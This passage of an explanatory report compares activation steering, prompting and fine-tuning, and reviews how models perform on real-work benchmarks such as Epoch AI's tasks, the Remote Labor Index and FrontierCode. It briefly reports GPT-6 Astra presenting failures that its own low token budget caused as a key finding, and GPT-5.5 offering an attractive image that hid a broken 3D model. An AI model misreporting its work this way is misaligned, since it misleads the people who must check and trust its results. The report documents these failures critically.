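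About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make responses either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. Some of these changes are hard to separate from the target, as with formality and reading difficulty. For example, a user who wants more thorough answers probably expects more explanation.

Other side effects are harder to predict. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% were like this, with one effect positive and the other negative. Researchers often use the similarity between two steering directions to predict side effects, but it can't predict both effects in such a pair because it is the same whichever behaviour is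 steered. In these models, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently:

predicted effect of steering i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i. W is a matrix that estimates how a change at one layer will appear a few layers later, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j there. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A positive total predicts that steering with vᵢ will increase behaviour j. The researchers fitted W and the probes to fewer than 2,100 ordinary, unsteered responses per model.

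Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the direction of the change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting the size of the change, which could be predicted better from how easily each behaviour changes in general. A developer could use the method to decide which behaviours to test first, but it gets the direction wrong too often to replace the tests.

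### What steering can cost in general ability

Steering may also make a model worse at unrelated work. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that finds and adjusts internal features to match a description such as "be funny". They used it to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. The 8-billion-parameter model got 64% right with no steering, 66% with a written instruction and 46% with Auto Steer. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 86%, 87% and 73%.

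Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviours than the instructions did. But when it steered the smaller model towards being educational, accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, so some of the drop may be due to garbled answers rather than lost knowledge, though the user gets no usable answer either way.

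Not every method costs this much. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty when hidden instructions told them to lie about a mistake. Adding the same direction to every token reduced the models' general abilities. The researchers then tried altering only the tokens that needed it:

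h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and otherwise h′ = h

Here v has length 1 and ρ measures how far the activations already lie in the honest direction. If ρ is below the threshold m, the program moves the activations to a target level s; otherwise it leaves them alone. This version and a related one generally preserved the models' abilities better, although the one shown here still reduced Llama's because the activations for many neutral questions fell below the threshold. In conversations of five to ten turns, the model kept up the intended behaviour under both versions and repeated itself less than under the constant push.

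The two versions raised Llama's score on MASK, a standard honesty test, from 54% to 81% and 76%. This is a promising use for activation steering because a written instruction to be honest would conflict with the instruction to lie. However, honesty is a broad target, and SteerEval also found steering most effective for broad targets.

### Comparing the three methods directly

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested all three approaches on the same tasks. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and up to 500 concepts that the model had to express while answering unrelated requests. The table gives results for the smaller model. Another model rated every quality from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model:

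| | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Instruction with fixed wording | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Training a small set of added parameters (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Training the whole model | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Activation steering, difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
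| Activation steering, trained and adaptive (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The best activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than any instruction, but its answers were less relevant to the user's question. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable, since adding an unrelated concept makes an answer less relevant, and expressing it more strongly makes the loss greater. Yang and colleagues also combined 11 measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics and safety. On both models, every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than the tailored instructions also had larger side effects overall. The figures for training the whole model cover only 13 concepts, so they are less certain than the rest.

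On this evidence, a well-written instruction is the best of the three methods for getting specific content into an answer with little loss elsewhere. Further training can improve a skill that instructions alone don't bring out, but the developer has to reward what should stay the same as well as what should change. Activation steering allows the finest control over the strength of a change, but its side effects grow with the intended effect. None of these benchmarks measures how close a model comes to a precise, requested amount of change, as Chang and colleagues did, so they don't show which method would be best at making an email only slightly more formal.

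The results may also differ for the most capable models. Outside researchers can't access the activations of closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they work with open-weight models, and most of the ones in these studies had 2 to 14 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost fewer points under Auto Steer than the small one did, which suggests that larger models may tolerate steering better. Larger models also tend to follow written instructions better, so activation steering would have to improve faster than prompting to overtake it.

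## How test results compare with performance on real work

Most of the tests so far isolate one weakness at a time, such as a missed constraint or an unrequested edit. People who give a model real work judge the whole result, often by standards that weren't in the request. Their judgments are the best check on whether the three gaps matter in practice and whether high benchmark scores carry over to real work.

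### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time three tasks that people at Epoch AI had actually done, most of which came from his own job. The agents failed all three, as Ho describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*

Epoch AI then built a larger collection of tasks from work its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method. A model has to gather background information, use tools and hand in finished work. Epoch AI grades the work against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

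In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each, but Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The score also doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning these into experiments someone could run.

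*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests in November, in which Epoch AI graded six models' work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

The lack of any passes is partly due to how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing most of what remains, however much they improve.

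The two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the index did not predict the 17-point gap between them. It was a better predictor for their predecessors. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164, and those two also tied on the October tasks.

One employer's tasks can't show which model is better at work in general, either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

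### Which faults fit the three gaps

Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it produced a chart too crowded to communicate much. A human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one. This is a steering failure because the examples showed the style Epoch AI wanted and the model didn't match it.

GPT-6 Astra made a mistake closer to a failure of common sense. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though the low budget had caused them. This is only a loose example of a common-sense failure, because token budgets are specialist knowledge.

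Other faults fall outside the three gaps. Hong found that on research tasks, models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. Such a model may have all the facts and follow the instructions, but it misjudges what is new or important.

The models also relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. The rewriting experiment by Chang and colleagues showed that a model relying on its first attempt can perform below its actual ability. A model that prefers its own work is also less likely to replace its first draft. This preference resembles the poor discrimination that Rabanser and colleagues found on open-ended tasks.

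A single poor piece of work can't show a lack of consistency, because the next attempt might be just as poor. Programming tests with repeated runs are more informative. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) had models attempt 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, three times each, for 63 runs in total. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were on the one task it never solved. Inconsistency explains only the other two, which were on one or two tasks, so it solved the remaining 18 or 19 every time.

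### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety from 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed every project for a paying client on the hiring website Upwork. They reported spending an average of 29 hours on each and charged an average of $600, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

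An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if they think a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 paid to the freelancers, or about $287 per successful project, so it had mostly completed the cheaper ones.

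About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on roughly 16% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. For Fable 5, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the judges could evaluate only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The higher figure matches 35 successes out of 218 and the lower one 38 out of 240, so the judges probably evaluated the other 22 projects later. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

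Some of the rise came from changes to the test setup. The first evaluations allowed one hour per project and provided little relevant software. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with more time and better software, though it may not have had the reviewer. In the July evaluations, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, so better models account for a good part of the improvement.

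Many of the remaining failures come from a lack of skill, which better robustness, common sense and steerability would not fix. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

The agents' success rates did not fall as projects got longer, so METR's time horizons don't apply to this kind of work. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

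### Code that a maintainer would accept

Software provides a clearer test of unstated requirements because open-source maintainers decide which changes to accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability.

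FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, grades solutions by the maintainers' standards. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They wrote short requests and listed what an acceptable solution must do. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse any change that failed them. A solution that fails one of these scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for qualities such as style, good tests and staying within the scope of the request.

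Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and more blocking criteria in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. They had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 44.2% on the previous version. The stricter test therefore separates the models much more clearly. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

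A solution that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. The share of solutions that met every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the score, which for Opus 5.5 means at least 45.5%.

The benchmark's thoroughness criteria test whether an agent meets a hidden constraint, in this case a requirement that the programming request doesn't state. For example, a request might mention a bug in one piece of code when a related piece has the same bug. A careful programmer would look for the second bug and fix both. But the scope criteria penalise unnecessary changes, so an agent can't do well just by rewriting everything nearby.

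OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified counted tests of unstated requirements as unfair. Cognition considers such a test fair if the agent could have inferred the requirement from the request and the existing code. The rule is reasonable, though people can disagree about what a programmer should infer.

The standard may also be higher than the one these projects apply to people. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project originally made, and Cognition's reviewers often found that the original change missed an unusual case.

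### Tasks that come neatly packaged

Even paid work becomes tidier when researchers turn it into a test. Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index alongside GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law. All three give an agent one written brief and grade what it hands in. An employee would usually ask questions, get feedback on a draft and know something about the company's policies. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also provide only the files needed for the task, so the agent doesn't have to search through years of old folders.

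In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A single "real work" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the work was. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but as assistants for separate tasks rather than replacements for whole jobs. People would spend less time doing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

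Models fully succeed much less often when the material is messier. Artificial Analysis based its AA-Briefcase test on projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, such as emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met at least half of the criteria.

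### Useful despite the gaps

A model can fall short of all these standards and still save people a lot of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list, with notes drawn from Auden's writing. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors.

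The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but it had detected none of them on its own. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, also had it plan a business meant to take only 20 minutes of his time a month. The plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. He doubted the model could run the business alone but thought he could make a serious attempt with a few hours of human work a week.

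Whether this kind of help pays depends on the cost of checking and correcting it. If the person checking catches every fault, using the model saves money when

A + V + (1 − p)R < H

Here H is the cost of having a person do the job, A the cost of running the model and V the cost of checking its work. The work has a chance p of being acceptable, and R is the cost of fixing it if it isn't.

Suppose a report takes $400 worth of an analyst's time. If a model's draft costs $10 to produce, $40 to check and $150 to correct, the total is $200, half as much. Even if every draft needs correcting, a model that never meets Epoch AI's employee standard could still be worth using for these reports.

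If a bad result is useless and someone has to start again, R equals H and the condition becomes A + V < pH. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's 15.8% success rate and the average fee of $600 give a pH of about $95. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, so projects that used the whole budget would lose money on average, even before the cost of checking the results. Most projects should cost less than the limit, and a client could choose the kinds of project the model does well. But a client who delegated every project and paid a freelancer to redo the failures would save little, if anything.

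A proof in Lean or a chart with an obvious mistake is easy to check, but checking takes much more work when the result looks right. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client would have had to open the 3D file to find out. Similarly, a reader of GPT-6 Astra's experiment would have had to examine the failed runs to see that the "finding" came from the token budget.

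Using another model to check the work only partly solves this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The automated judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, and the reviewing agent improved the work it sent back. AI reviewers can therefore improve a draft without being reliable enough to approve it. Having a model attempt a task several times has the same limitation, because someone still has to recognise which attempt is good.

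The three gaps also require different amounts of checking. Anyone who reads the advice to walk to the car wash can reject it in seconds. A missing line about the garden is harder to notice, because the user has to compare the new email with the old one. If a model fails unpredictably, its user has to check every result.

When a model works unattended, nobody pays for checking but every mistake gets through. If L is the average loss from a mistake, leaving the model to work alone saves money when

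A + (1 − p)L < H

Suppose a clerk spends $5 worth of time on each invoice, the model costs 10 cents per invoice, and each wrong payment costs the company $500. The model would have to get more than 99% of invoices right to cost less than the clerk. At 96% accuracy, it would cost an average of $20.10 per invoice, about four times as much as the clerk, though a full comparison would also count the clerk's own mistakes. If the clerk spent $1 worth of time checking each invoice, caught every mistake and redid the 4% that were wrong, the average would fall to $1.30. If the company could instead reverse a wrong payment for $10, it could leave the model unattended at 96% accuracy and pay an average of 50 cents per invoice.
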